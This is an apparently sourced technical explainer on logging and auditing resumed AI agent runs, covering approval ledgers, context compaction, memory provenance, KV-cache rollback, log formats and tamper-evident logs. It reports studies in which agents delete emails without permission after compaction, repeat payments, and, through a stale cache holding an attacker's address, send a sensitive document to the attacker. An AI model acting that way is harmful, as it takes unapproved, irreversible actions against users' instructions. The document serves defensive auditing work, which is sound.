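Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the process on 12,000 schedules covering twelve points of failure. They found no duplicate effects as long as the outside service honoured the keys, but duplicates returned when it ignored them. The whole procedure took less than a millisecond on average, so speed is a poor reason to leave it out. A harder obstacle is that operators often don't control the services their agents call and can't make those services accept keys.

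### One approval, several executions

An agent that doesn't know whether its action succeeded may ask to do it again. To measure how often this happens, Xu and colleagues gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and credential changes, and left the outcome of each action uncertain in one of four ways. With three repetitions, this made 10,152 trials, and the agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8 per cent of them. The rate was 58 per cent when the confirmation got lost, 46 per cent after a timeout, and 24 per cent after a handover to another agent or a restart, which Xu and colleagues counted together.

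These figures count requests, so they don't show how often customers would pay twice. That depends on what checks the request. A common safeguard is a single-use token, which permits one action and then expires. Suppose a user approves one transfer of $500. The agent uses its token and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost. If the agent asks again, the system may issue a second token, because it only checks whether each token has been used. In the trials, a system of this kind issued a new token for every repeated request.

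The remedy is to count uses of the approval itself. Xu and colleagues define an authorisation as

*α* = (*σ*, *e*, *b*)

Here *σ* identifies the user, the operation, its arguments and its target, *e* is the event in which the user confirmed it, and *b* is the number of times the action may happen. (They write *e* with a subscript for the user.) The session and the program carrying out the action are not part of this identity. A resumed run with a new session identifier therefore draws on the same allowance as the run before it. When the ledger works as intended,

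*N*(effects) ≤ *N*(admitted) ≤ *N*(issued) ≤ *b*

The ledger can't issue more uses than the user approved, or admit more for execution than it issued. It can enforce both of these limits by itself. The number of real effects can't exceed the number of uses admitted, but enforcing this limit also requires a service that honours the idempotency key.

The ledger also has to recognise a repeated action even if the agent words its second request differently. In a test on 27 high-risk tools, a simpler comparison missed 13.9 per cent of equivalent requests. Rules written for each tool cut this to 0.9 per cent.

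As of May 2026, OpenAI says a resumed Codex run keeps the original transcript, plan history and approvals, so developers don't have to approve the same kind of command again. When an approval covers only one payment, though, the next run also needs a record of whether it has been used. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the count of uses in permanent storage outside the prompt, because rollbacks and retries can cut or repeat parts of the transcript.

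### What compaction leaves out

Claude's guide shows what compaction looks like in a Claude Code log. When a conversation reached about 167,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), the harness wrote a boundary record with the conversation's size, whether the compaction was automatic or manual, and the identifier of the last message before it. A summary followed, stored as a user message with a flag marking it as software-generated. A reader who overlooks the flag could attribute the summary to the user. One session ran for 21 hours and was compacted five times.

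Claude Code's log keeps the original messages, as in Anthropic's hosted service. But if the developer resumes the session, Claude Code loads only the last summary, any messages the compaction left out of that summary, and everything since the compaction.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to a user's standing instructions during compaction. Its first experiment was modelled on an incident in February 2026, when an agent called OpenClaw deleted email belonging to Meta's AI alignment director after she had told it to confirm before acting. A user asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told to. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. A scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to carry on, but did not give it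 permission to delete anything.

The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but it deleted some afterwards in 30. The summaries kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries dropped it. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Dropping the instruction clearly led to more deletions, but the agent sometimes deleted emails even when the instruction was still in its context.

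Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 instructions into long conversations and checked whether the summaries kept them. The methods they tested kept 17 per cent on average, but results varied widely. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none of the instructions given at the start. GPT-5.4-mini, the one proprietary model in the test, kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent, depending on the setting. On one set of conversations, retention reached about 90 per cent when the conversations were only 10,000 tokens long. Stating an instruction more forcefully, repeating it or giving it later improved retention.

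Some of the test conversations were also artificial, made by joining many separate chats, which probably makes a passing instruction easier to overlook. That can't explain all of the loss, because no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of the 126 instructions in a set of real coding tasks, whose authors had written them into the original request. Still, the study tested no leading commercial model as a summariser, so 17 per cent isn't an estimate for the agents that most companies use now.

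A small model read each message from the user, copied out any standing instructions, and appended the list to the summary. This simple change kept over 90 per cent of the instructions, many more than any of the summaries kept on their own.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest that rewriting, rather than shortening, causes the loss. They cite an experiment in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising them. This support is indirect, because the experiment measured how many coding problems the agent solved, not how many instructions survived. The explanation is still plausible, since the placeholders leave the user's own words untouched.

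In most of the inbox sessions with deletions, the model no longer had the user's instruction not to act when it deleted the emails. A complete linked log, including the messages before compaction, would still show the instruction followed by the deletions, so an investigator shouldn't conclude from that sequence alone that the agent disobeyed.

The same mistake is possible when a new run starts from a summary. A correlation event shows which run came before, but not which parts of that run's history reached the resumed model, so the auditor also needs the text that the harness sent. With that text, the auditor can distinguish a bad summary, which the operator can fix without changing the model, from a model that ignored an instruction it received.

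### Memory that loses its source

Some agents also keep a memory that outlasts any one task. Software reads old conversations and stores short notes, such as "The user lives in Seattle". *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines what these notes leave out, such as who made the claim. The note about Seattle can be the same whether the user gave her own address or somebody else reported it. An agent may reasonably update her profile in the first case, but should ask her first in the second.

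Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations that contained the same claim but differed in who had made it. They tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one memory lost the limits that its source should have placed on its use. The other combination stored none of these claims.

The problem was less constant than the count of 48 suggests. On average, it affected 17.8 per cent of the claims that should have carried a limit, with model averages ranging from 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 30.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the software stored only 26 per cent of these claims in any form, so about two thirds of the stored claims had lost their limits.

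When the researchers gave agents notes that omitted the source of a claim, the agents took an action they should not have taken in about half of the cases. In a test of the whole process, from conversation to action, the rate was 16.9 per cent. Storing a label with each note to show what its source permitted reduced the rate to zero. The agents completed about 40 per cent of the legitimate tasks with or without the labels.

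Memory can carry information between runs that are not linked in a chain. The note about Seattle, for example, may come from a different task months earlier. An agent can start a new task, correctly record that the run has no predecessor, and still act on something from an old conversation. To trace that influence, an investigator needs a link from the note to its source.

Losses can also build on one another. Shah and Kathrotia point out that if software writes memories from a summary, an error in the summary becomes a stored fact. Repeated compaction may have a similar effect. If each pass kept 90 per cent of a user's instructions and the losses were independent, five passes would leave about 59 per cent. Nobody seems to have measured the loss over repeated compactions, and Wang and colleagues tested only single ones. Later passes might lose less, because an instruction that makes it into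 a short summary may well be easier to keep the next time.

### A cache that outlives a rollback

If an application rolls back a conversation by deleting part of it but the server keeps the old key/value (KV) cache, the deleted text can still influence the model. The cache holds intermediate values that a language model computes for each token it reads. A server can store these values so that it doesn't have to process the same text again on the next call.

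Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested this with an agent that had to send a sensitive document to an approved recipient. The agent first explored a line of work that contained an attacker's address. The application rejected that work and removed it from the transcript. Zhang and Yang then asked for the final decision under two conditions, one with the old cache and one with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. The new text sent to the model was identical in both.

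They ran 63 tests, using seven open-weight models, three routes for the attacker's text and three degrees of forcefulness. The agent sent the document to the attacker in 25 tests with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. When they replaced the attacker's address in the old cache with neutral text, keeping the cache the same length, all 25 failures disappeared. This is strong evidence that the content of the deleted text caused the failures. Text that only mentioned a recipient, without giving a command, was enough in 7 of 21 tests.

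All 25 failures came from four of the seven models. The other three never sent the document to the wrong place, although their caches were just as out of date. The rollback feature in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, restored the transcript correctly but didn't solve the problem, because it left the cache unchanged.

The fault occurs only if a server or application keeps one session's cache across the rollback. Many servers instead look up stored values by matching the exact text of each request, which Zhang and Yang point out is safe here because deleted text no longer matches anything. They couldn't determine what commercial providers do internally, so their result of 25 out of 63 shows that the effect is real and can be serious, but not how often it happens in practice.

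This kind of influence leaves very little evidence. In all 63 tests, the request that led to the decision did not contain the attacker's address. An auditor could have a correct link to the restored checkpoint and the exact text sent after it, and still not see why the document went to the wrong recipient. The log would also have to record whether the server rebuilt its cache after the rollback.

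## Which fields does the log need?

An investigator reading the log of a resumed task has much the same questions about every action: who took it, for whom and with what permission, what input the agent had, and what the result was. The investigator also wants to know the order of events and which earlier run the agent was continuing. The table lists the fields that record this information.

| Question | Fields | What nobody can tell without them |
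|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Identifiers of the agent, run and session; versions of the model, harness and settings | Whether two logs come from one restarted agent or from two agents |
| For whom? | The person or organisation that asked, and any agents that passed the request on | Whose instruction led to the action |
| With what permission? | The approval's identifier, limits and expiry, and how often the agent has used it | Whether an approval for 40 refunds covered this one |
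| On what input? | The text the harness sent to the model, and the arguments the model gave to the tool | Whether the model ignored an instruction or never received it |
| With what result? | An intent before the action and an outcome after it, with "unknown" as a permitted value | Which actions may have happened without leaving a result |
| In what order? | A sequence number, a timestamp and the record that led to this one | Whether the approval came before the payment |
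| Continuing what? | The predecessor, its last record, and whether the new run continues, forks from or replaces it | Which of many possible histories is the true one |

No standard requires all of these fields, but three proposals each cover some of them. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a log format for an agent's sessions. *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026) defines event records for tracing a failure to its cause. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) concentrates on agents that act for someone and hand work to other agents. All three are Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises many of the internet's protocols. None of them is an IETF standard, and each expires after six months unless renewed.

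### Who acted, for whom and with what permission?

Sharif recommends giving each agent an identifier that stays the same across restarts. In the refund example, sessions s-31 and s-58 would then share an agent identifier if the second was a restart, which would help the auditor rule out two separate agents. A shared identifier wouldn't show that the second session continued the first, because one agent may handle many tasks in a day. The log also needs a run identifier, since two processes can have the same session open.

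The log needs the names of both the model that the harness requested and the model that answered. These can differ, as Hou and colleagues found when a gateway switched models. OpenTelemetry has a separate field for each, while Sharif's format has only one model field, which is optional.

Kühlewind and Birkholz give an example of why the log should identify the person the agent is acting for. A user asks her agent to book a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. To claim a refund, she has to know which of the three agents departed from her request. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore put two fields in each record of an action, one for the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acted and one for everyone in the chain from that person to the agent.

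Sharif's format has no obvious place for the manager's advance approval of 40 refunds, because its nearest field covers a person who intervened in an action. The format's "approve" decision type describes a decision by the agent itself, but an auditor could easily mistake it for a human approval.

An agent's permissions can change during a task, so recording them once at the start isn't enough. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a record for each change, with the old permission, the new one, what triggered the change and who made it. An auditor can read these records in order to work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

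In one of Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample records, an agent creates a calendar entry at 10:00 using permission to write to the calendar. In another, with the same trace identifier, the user extends the agent's permission from reading to writing at 10:02. Kühlewind and Birkholz use these samples only to illustrate each record type, but an auditor who found them in a real log would have to ask what permission the agent had at 10:00. The permission in the first sample also expires at 11:00, so a run that resumed in the afternoon couldn't rely on it.

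An expiry time limits when an agent can use an approval, but not how often. For payments, the log also needs a count of how many times each approval has been used, as in Xu and colleagues' ledger.

### Inputs and results

The fullest record of an input is the text itself. OpenTelemetry records the chat history only if the developer opts in, and Sharif's records contain only a hash of the input. An auditor can use the hash to check whether a text produced later matches the original, but she can't recover a lost text from it. For a resumed run, the harness should therefore store the first prompt and log both its location and its hash.

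Pei calls its structure for this an evidence reference. It can hold a hash, a location, and labels for how sensitive the content is and where the evidence came from (observed, self-reported or derived). In the refund example, a receipt from the payment company would be observed evidence. The agent's closing message that it had sent all the refunds would be self-reported, and Li's experiment suggests treating such messages with caution. Pei requires the self-reported label on any explanation a model gives of its own decisions.

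The result field needs a value for actions whose outcome is unknown. Pei's status field allows "started", "ok", "error", "cancelled" and "unknown". Sharif's outcomes are "success", "failure", "timeout", "denied" and "escalated". If the harness crashed while sending the refund for order 126, the correct entry is "unknown". Sharif's list has no equivalent, and if the harness wrote "failure" instead, the next run might refund the customer again.

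### How the Agent Audit Trail records a session

Sharif's draft specifies in detail how to log an agent's starts, stops and crashes. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, is its only author. The first version appeared in March 2026 and version 01 in August. The header gives the intended status as "Standards Track", but that is the author's aim, and the IETF has not adopted the draft.

Every record must have twelve fields:

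- the record's own identifier and a timestamp
- the agent's identifier and software version
- the session identifier
- the type of action, its details and its outcome
- a trust level from L0 to L4, for how strongly others have verified the agent's identity
- the identifier and the hash of the previous record
- the phase, which is whether the recorder wrote the record before, during or after the action

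Sharif added the phase in version 01 because a log written entirely after the fact can't prove that anyone checked an action before it happened. If the agent's request is denied or passed to a human, the recorder must write that decision before any execution.

The rule is broader for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. The recorder must write a record before any payment, other change outside the agent, or handover to another agent. It should write a second record afterwards that gives the result and points back to the first. This same intent-first logging would have shown the auditor that order 126 needed checking. The broader rule is optional for other systems, which probably include an ordinary refund agent.

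In the two-record scheme, "success" in a record written before the action means only that the agent had permission to proceed. If the first refund run had used this scheme, it would have written two records for each of its 25 completed refunds and one for order 126, all 51 marked "success". Anyone who counted successes without checking the phase would get the wrong number of refunds.

The phase is also only as reliable as the software that writes it. In the draft's worked example, a payment agent checks a customer against a sanctions list. The example labels the record of that check as written before the action, but the record includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known in advance. This is presumably an error in the draft, but a real recorder could make the same mistake, and an auditor can't detect it from the label.

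The extra records need little storage or processing time. By Sharif's figures, a record takes up 500 to 2,000 bytes, and hashing and signing it takes about 2 milliseconds. An agent that writes 10,000 records a day would need 10 to 20 megabytes of storage per day.

#### Starting, pausing and closing

A session begins with a "genesis" record, which should list the agent's tools and include a hash of its configuration. The session should end with a closing record that gives the number of records and the session's duration. In between, the recorder can log pause and resume events, each with an optional reason such as "scheduled", "manual" or "error_recovery".

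The pause and resume events suit a developer who stops on Monday and reopens the same session on Tuesday. The log would record both days' work in one unbroken sequence, with the pause and resume between them. Because the format has no run identifier, only those two events would show that a second run had begun.

If a user opened the same session in two windows at once, the log would break the rules in Sharif's draft. Each record must follow exactly one other, and two records in a session can't share a parent. Parallel work must use separate sessions, and the original session must refer to each new one in a handover record. However, the draft's list of fields for handover records doesn't include the new session's identifier, so each developer would have to invent a field name for it.

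#### After a crash

If an agent crashes and resumes in the same session, the recorder must insert a recovery record to document the gap. This is an error record with fields for an error code, a message, a category and whether the agent could continue. It has no field for actions in progress when the agent stopped.

If the agent never wrote a closing record, the session counts as "orphaned". A monitoring program should detect this and write the record itself, with the outcome "failure" and the trigger "crash_recovery".

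The choice may depend on whether a monitor closes the old session before the agent resumes. In the refund example, 27 minutes pass between the last refund in s-31 and the start of s-58, and a monitor could easily close s-31 in that time. Sharif defines a session as ending with its closing record, so the resumed agent would then need a new session.

That new session would have no link to the old one. Its genesis record must leave the previous record's identifier and hash empty. None of the draft's listed fields identifies a predecessor session, and the worked example and implementation notes in the appendices don't add one. The draft requires only one kind of reference between sessions, from an original session to its parallel offshoots, which doesn't cover a restart after a crash.

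The two refund logs could therefore pass every check Sharif lists for software that validates logs, because those checks cover one session at a time. Under the draft, records can hold extra details, and programs that process them should preserve any they don't recognise. A developer could therefore already put a whole correlation event in the genesis record, but only that developer's tools could interpret it until others agree on the field names.

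### What OpenTelemetry and W3C PROV can express

Pei's draft comes closer to linking the two refund runs. It requires a session identifier that stays the same for the whole task and so serves as a correlation identifier. (Sharif uses the same field name for a single session, so anyone merging logs in the two formats has to rename one of the fields.) The draft also lets an event list several parent events and includes an event type for restoring a checkpoint. The first event of s-58 could therefore list the last event of s-31 as its parent. The draft has no field for recording whether the new run continues the old one, forks from it or replaces it.

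OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* (April 2026 version) includes identifiers for the agent and the conversation. If the second refund run reopened the first one's conversation, both would carry the same conversation identifier. If it started a new conversation, the identifiers would differ and no dedicated field would connect the runs. The conversation identifier may also be missing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends that monitoring software fill it in when it is readily available, and developers who manage the conversation history themselves can choose to add it.

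These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry. On 21 August, the conventions still had "Development" status and no official release.

The separate convention for sessions does have a field for a previous session, also at the Development stage. However, OpenTelemetry defines it as the user's previous session, which isn't always the previous session for the task. If the developer asked the agent an unrelated question on Monday evening, software that followed the definition would link Tuesday's billing work to that question. The field also can't describe a reopened session, because the old and new identifiers must differ.

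The span link is still the best fit in OpenTelemetry, and it belongs to the stable part of the standard. The monitoring company New Relic recommends links for workflows whose steps run past the normal limits of a trace. A developer can record the type of continuation as an attribute on the link.

Links can help even when the harness doesn't know the predecessor's identifier. *Otel.Trace.Link*, the documentation for an OpenTelemetry library, quotes the standard's advice that software should still record a link whose identifiers are all zeros if it contains other details. A harness that knows it is resuming a task but has lost the old identifier could use such a link to record this, so that an auditor could distinguish the resumed task from a new one.

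Traces have two weaknesses as evidence of a crash. OpenTelemetry software normally exports a span only when the operation ends, so the operation interrupted by the crash is the one most likely to be missing. Sampling can also discard the link between the resumed task and the earlier run. If the system keeps any event from a session, Pei recommends also keeping the task's boundaries, recovery attempts and references to checkpoints.

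W3C PROV takes a different approach. It describes history as a set of relations between activities, the things they use or produce, and the people, organisations or programs responsible. In the notation of W3C's *PROV DM*, the restart in the refund example might look like this:

```
wasInformedBy(run-58, run-31)
wasGeneratedBy(checkpoint-10, run-31, -)
used(run-58, checkpoint-10, -)
wasStartedBy(run-58, crash-alert, health-check, -)
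actedOnBehalfOf(refund-agent, manager-4, run-58)
```

The first line records that something passed from the first run to the second, and the next two identify it as a checkpoint. The fourth line gives the reason for the second run, an alert from a health check. The auditor can now tell that the restart was automatic, whereas the original logs left open whether a scheduled job or an impatient manager had caused it. The last line identifies the manager as the person the agent acted for. The dashes stand for omitted times.

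PROV can also record who made these statements, by grouping them into a named "bundle" and attributing the bundle to someone. This matters for the last line because the harness may have treated the manager's approval as covering the second run without checking.

PROV has been a W3C standard since 2013. It can describe almost any history, but it has no built-in terms for a fork, an unfinished approval or an action with an unknown outcome. A developer would have to define these as extra attributes.

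| Format | How it could connect s-58 to s-31 | What a developer would have to add | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif's draft | No listed field | The whole link | One author's working document |
| Pei's draft | Shared session identifier and a parent event | Type of continuation | One author's working document |
| OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI | Shared conversation identifier, if the run reopens the conversation | Order of the runs and type of continuation | Development |
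| OpenTelemetry session event | Identifier of the user's previous session | The exact run and type of continuation | Development |
| OpenTelemetry span link | Pointer from the new span to the old one | Type of continuation | Stable |
| W3C PROV | Relations between the runs and the checkpoint | Type of continuation, open approvals and unknown outcomes | Finished standard |

A team that already uses OpenTelemetry could cover much of what the log needs with a shared task identifier and a span link from each resumed run to the run before it. The team would still have to decide what to record about approvals and unfinished actions.

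### A complete correlation event

The invented JSON record below shows what a harness could write at the start of the second refund run. No vendor or standard uses this exact set of fields. In this example, the first run logged an intent before each refund, so its log has 52 records: one for the start, two for each of the 25 completed refunds, and an intent for order 126. The harness had saved a checkpoint after the tenth refund, at record 21. The hashes are shortened.

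```json
{
  "event_type": "run_resumed",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-09T09:40:02Z",
  "sequence": 2,
  "task_id": "refunds-101-140",
  "agent_id": "refund-agent",
  "session_id": "s-58",
  "run_id": "run-58",
  "relation": "continues",
  "predecessor": {
    "session_id": "s-31",
    "run_id": "run-31",
    "last_sequence": 52,
    "last_record_hash": "5e1c...b07a"
  },
  "interruption": {
    "reason": "process_crash",
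    "reported_by": "health-check"
  },
  "checkpoint": {
    "id": "checkpoint-10",
    "last_sequence_included": 21
  },
  "context_carried_over": {
    "kind": "summary",
    "location": "prompts/s-58/first",
    "hash": "c94d...21fe"
  },
  "open_approvals": [
    {
      "approval_id": "approval-7",
      "approved_by": "manager-4",
      "scope": "one refund per order, orders 101-140",
      "uses_allowed": 40,
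      "uses_confirmed": 25,
      "uses_unknown": 1
    }
  ],
  "unknown_outcomes": [
    {
      "predecessor_sequence": 52,
      "action": "refund",
      "order": 126,
      "idempotency_key": "approval-7-use-26"
    }
  ],
  "versions": {
    "model": "example-model-3.1",
    "harness": "2.8.0",
    "config_hash": "80aa...4d13",
    "changed_since_predecessor": []
  },
  "declared_by": {
    "component": "harness",
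    "basis": "read the log of run-31"
  }
}
```

The harness should save this event before the new run takes any action. It is record 2, after the opening record and before the first refund.

The `relation` field needs a value for every new run. It would be "none" for the first run of a task and "unknown" for a run whose predecessor the harness can't find. Leaving the field out would make these two cases look the same. A run that combines the work of several earlier runs would need a list of predecessors instead of the single one used here.

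The event shows that the first run's log ends at record 52, but the checkpoint covers only the first 21 records. Records 22 to 52 include the refunds for orders 111 to 125. If the summary leaves them out, the model will start with no information about 15 payments that customers have already received. The event includes the summary's location so that the auditor can read it and check.

The approval has three counts because subtracting 25 from 40 leaves 15 uses, one of which may already have paid for order 126. The new run can safely issue 14 refunds, for orders 127 to 140, but must check whether order 126 was refunded before acting on it. If the payment service supports idempotency keys, the run could instead repeat the request for order 126 with its original key without paying twice.

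The `versions` field shows whether the model or settings changed when the task resumed. A shared session identifier would hide such a change. Here the list of changes is empty, so the second run used the same model and settings as the first.

The final field records which program declared the link and on what basis. A harness that has read the earlier log gives better evidence than one that copied an identifier from a command line. Either link could still be wrong, but the investigator would then know which program to examine.

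A small team that doesn't want to log every field can start with those that nobody can reliably reconstruct later: the previous run, its last record, the type of continuation and the list of unknown outcomes. A company can often recover the model and harness versions from its deployment records, and the approval from the manager's own system.

### Putting records in order

The simplest way to order records is by timestamp, but a wrong clock can put runs in the wrong order. Suppose the second refund run took place on a machine whose clock was two hours slow. Its log would span 07:40 to 08:01, while the first run's log spanned 09:00 to 09:13. An auditor who sorted both by time would conclude that s-58 had paid all 40 refunds before the manager's approved run began. It would then appear that the approved run had made the 25 duplicates and that s-58 had paid customers without approval.

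If a timestamp is off by whole hours, the error most likely comes from a mix-up over time zones or daylight saving. Sharif requires every timestamp to include its offset from Coordinated Universal Time to guard against this. Clocks can still be wrong for other reasons. For example, a virtual machine restored from a saved state may briefly keep the old time.

When agents act quickly, small clock errors can put log records in the wrong order. Sharif requires an alert if a clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds. In the draft's worked example, the agent sends a payment 10 milliseconds after approving it. One component writes both records, so their order is clear. If two machines had written them, a drift well within the limit could have placed the payment before its approval in the log.

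A sequence number avoids this problem within a run. The recorder increases it by one for each new record, so the order doesn't depend on a clock, and a missing number reveals a gap. Sharif's format has no sequence number but gets a similar result because it includes a reference to the previous record in each new one. It also requires that timestamps never go backwards within a session. That could produce false alarms, because correcting a fast clock would make the next record look earlier than the last.

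A restart can also duplicate sequence numbers. If the harness keeps the counter in the state it saves and restores, going back to the checkpoint resets the counter to 21. The new run then writes its own record 22, so the log has two different records with that number. The harness can prevent this by keeping the counter outside the restored state, or by giving each run its own sequence and citing the run and the number together. The example event uses the second method.

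Sequence numbers don't show the order of records from different programs. Record 30 from the harness may come before or after record 30 from the payment service. Pei therefore advises using sequence numbers, timestamps and causal links together. When a causal link and a timestamp disagree, the link takes precedence, because a refund, for example, can't come before the request that caused it.

The hash in the correlation event is a causal link of this kind. The harness can't compute the hash of record 52 until that record exists, so the event must have come after record 52, and so must everything the second run did after writing the event. In the example with the slow clock, the auditor could tell from this alone that the approved run paid first.

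The hash can't show that the first run had really stopped. A health check may wrongly flag a slow process as crashed and start a replacement while the original is still paying refunds. The last sequence number would help expose this. If the log of s-31 contains a record 53, the first run wrote something after the harness last read its log. The auditor should then consider whether both runs were active at once.

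If two forks work in parallel and neither refers to the other, causal links show that both acted after the split, but not which acted first. Timestamps can suggest the order, provided the investigator knows how far apart the clocks might have been. If two timestamps differ by less than that, she should treat the order as unknown.

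## How can a reader tell that records were changed or left out?

A reader can detect a changed record by recomputing hashes. A missing record is harder to detect, because the reader notices it only if something that survives refers to it. This is a particular problem for resumed tasks, since an operator can delete one session's whole log and leave the others intact.

### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value. The same text always gives the same value, and with a sound function nobody can in practice find a second text that also gives it. In a hash chain, the recorder (the software that writes the log) computes each record's hash from its text and the hash before it:

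*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁* ∥ *rₙ*)

Here *rₙ* is the text of record *n*, and *h₀* is a fixed starting value, usually zeros. A log of three records might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

```
record  content                    previous  hash
1       started refunds 101-140    0000      4c1e
2       refund order=101 paid      4c1e      9b70
3       refund order=102 paid      9b70      e25d
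```

To check the log, the reader starts at record 1 and recomputes every hash. If someone has changed "101" to "201" in record 2, its recomputed hash, say 1fa8, won't match the stored 9b70. The forger can replace the stored value with 1fa8, but record 3 still has 9b70 as the previous hash. Deleting record 2 leaves a mismatch at record 3 too.

The forger can also rewrite record 3 to match, which changes its hash too. The log is then consistent again, and the only sign of the forgery is that the last hash is no longer e25d. Deleting record 3 also leaves a consistent log. A reader can detect these changes only by comparing the log's last hash with a copy kept somewhere the forger couldn't reach. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, notes that somebody with full access to its own log can rewrite the whole table, and that only a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere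 will reveal it.

A broken chain doesn't prove tampering. Sharif lists two innocent causes, a crash while the recorder was writing and a storage fault. Crashes are common in resumed tasks, so an investigator should look for a record that explains the break before accusing anyone.

### Signatures and changing keys

Anyone can compute a hash, but only the holder of a private key can produce a digital signature that matches the corresponding public key. If the recorder signs each record, an outsider can no longer rewrite the log without detection, though the operator, who usually holds the key, still can.

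The reader also needs to get the public key from a trustworthy source. *The Agent Record* (2026), another Internet-Draft, explains that a forger can create a new key pair, sign a false log with the private key, and supply the public key with the log, so that every signature matches. Two outside reviewers each found a case in which the draft's checking software had trusted a key supplied in this way.

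An intruder who breaks into the machine can steal the signing key and use it to forge older records. Forward integrity protects against this. The recorder changes its key after every record and destroys the old one, so a stolen key can't be used to forge earlier records. Bellare and Yee first defined this property for audit logs, and their *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2003) gave constructions with security proofs.

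Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined changing keys with a hash chain. Their untrusted machine shares a starting key, *A₀*, with a trusted one. Leaving out the encryption, it does the following for each record *Dₙ*:

1. It extends the chain: *Yₙ* = *H*(*Yₙ₋₁* ∥ *Dₙ*).
2. It computes an authentication code, which only someone with the key can produce: *Zₙ* = MAC(*Aₙ*, *Yₙ*).
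3. It derives the next key, *Aₙ₊₁* = *H*(*Aₙ*), and erases *Aₙ*.

An intruder who breaks in after record 50 finds *A₅₁*. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the intruder can't recover *A₅₀* or forge record 50. The trusted machine still has *A₀* and can use it to recompute every key and check the log.

Schneier and Kelsey describe the limits of this method. After the break-in, the intruder controls what the machine writes to the log. Cryptography also can't prevent anyone from deleting records, and it can reveal the deletion only once the trusted machine checks the log.

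Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, pointed out that an intruder can also delete the newest records without the trusted machine detecting it, unless the machine knows how long the log should be. The closing record in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme prevents this once a log has closed properly, but a crashed run never writes one. Ma and Tsudik proposed combining all the authentication codes into one running value and erasing the separate codes, so that an intruder can't work out the value a shorter log would have had.

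Forward integrity suits a harness that records events accurately until someone takes it over. It offers little protection against an operator who is dishonest from the start, because that operator can keep the old keys.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check when the reader cares about only one record in a very long log. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value, the root, is left. With four records:

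```
left  = H(h1 ∥ h2)
right = H(h3 ∥ h4)
root  = H(left ∥ right)
```

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies record 3, *h*4 and the left-hand value. The reader computes *h*3, then the right-hand value, then the root, and compares that root with one obtained earlier. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 80 million records needs about 27 hashes. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a log of that size and produced proofs of 3 kilobytes, where a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

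The design assumes the operator may be dishonest throughout. The operator has to publish a signed root after each new record and provide two kinds of proof when challenged. A membership proof shows that a record is in the log. An incremental proof shows that a later root extends an earlier one, with no old record changed or removed. An operator who goes back and starts a different version of the log can't produce the incremental proof.

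The method works only if somebody issues the challenges. Crosby and Wallach note that an operator who knows nobody will audit a record can tamper with it undetected. Auditors also have to compare the roots they receive with one another, because an operator could show one log to a customer and another to a regulator.

| Method | What the reader can establish | Who could still deceive the reader |
|---|---|---|
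| Hash chain | The records match the latest hash | Anyone who can rewrite the whole log, if the reader has no independent copy of that hash |
| Signature | The holder of the key signed these records | The operator, or a thief with the key |
| Forward integrity | Nobody without the old keys altered records from before a break-in | An operator who kept the old keys |
| Merkle tree | A record is in the log, and a later log extends an earlier one | An operator who shows different roots to different readers |

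### When a whole session is missing

These methods usually protect one log at a time, so they can miss the deletion of an entire session. The example below is invented, and no published test seems to cover it, but each result follows from how hash chains work.

An agent works through a list of refunds in three sessions, A, B and C, each with its own chain. During B it pays some customers who are not on the list. The operator then deletes B's log.

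```
session  records  first previous hash  last hash
A        52       0000                 83d0
B        30       0000                 5b9e
C        44       0000                 f617
```

The logs of A and C still pass every check. Each chain starts from zeros, so nothing in C depends on B. The sequence numbers show no gap either, because they restart at 1 in each session.

Now suppose C begins with a correlation event that contains B's identifier, the number of its last record (30) and its last hash (5b9e). If the operator deletes B, C refers to a log that nobody can produce. The reader knows that B existed and had 30 records when C started, but not what they contained. The operator can't substitute an edited version of B, because the edited version's last hash would no longer be 5b9e.

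The event also reveals a shortened log. If the operator deleted only the last three records of B, a reader without the link couldn't tell B's log from that of a run that crashed slightly earlier.

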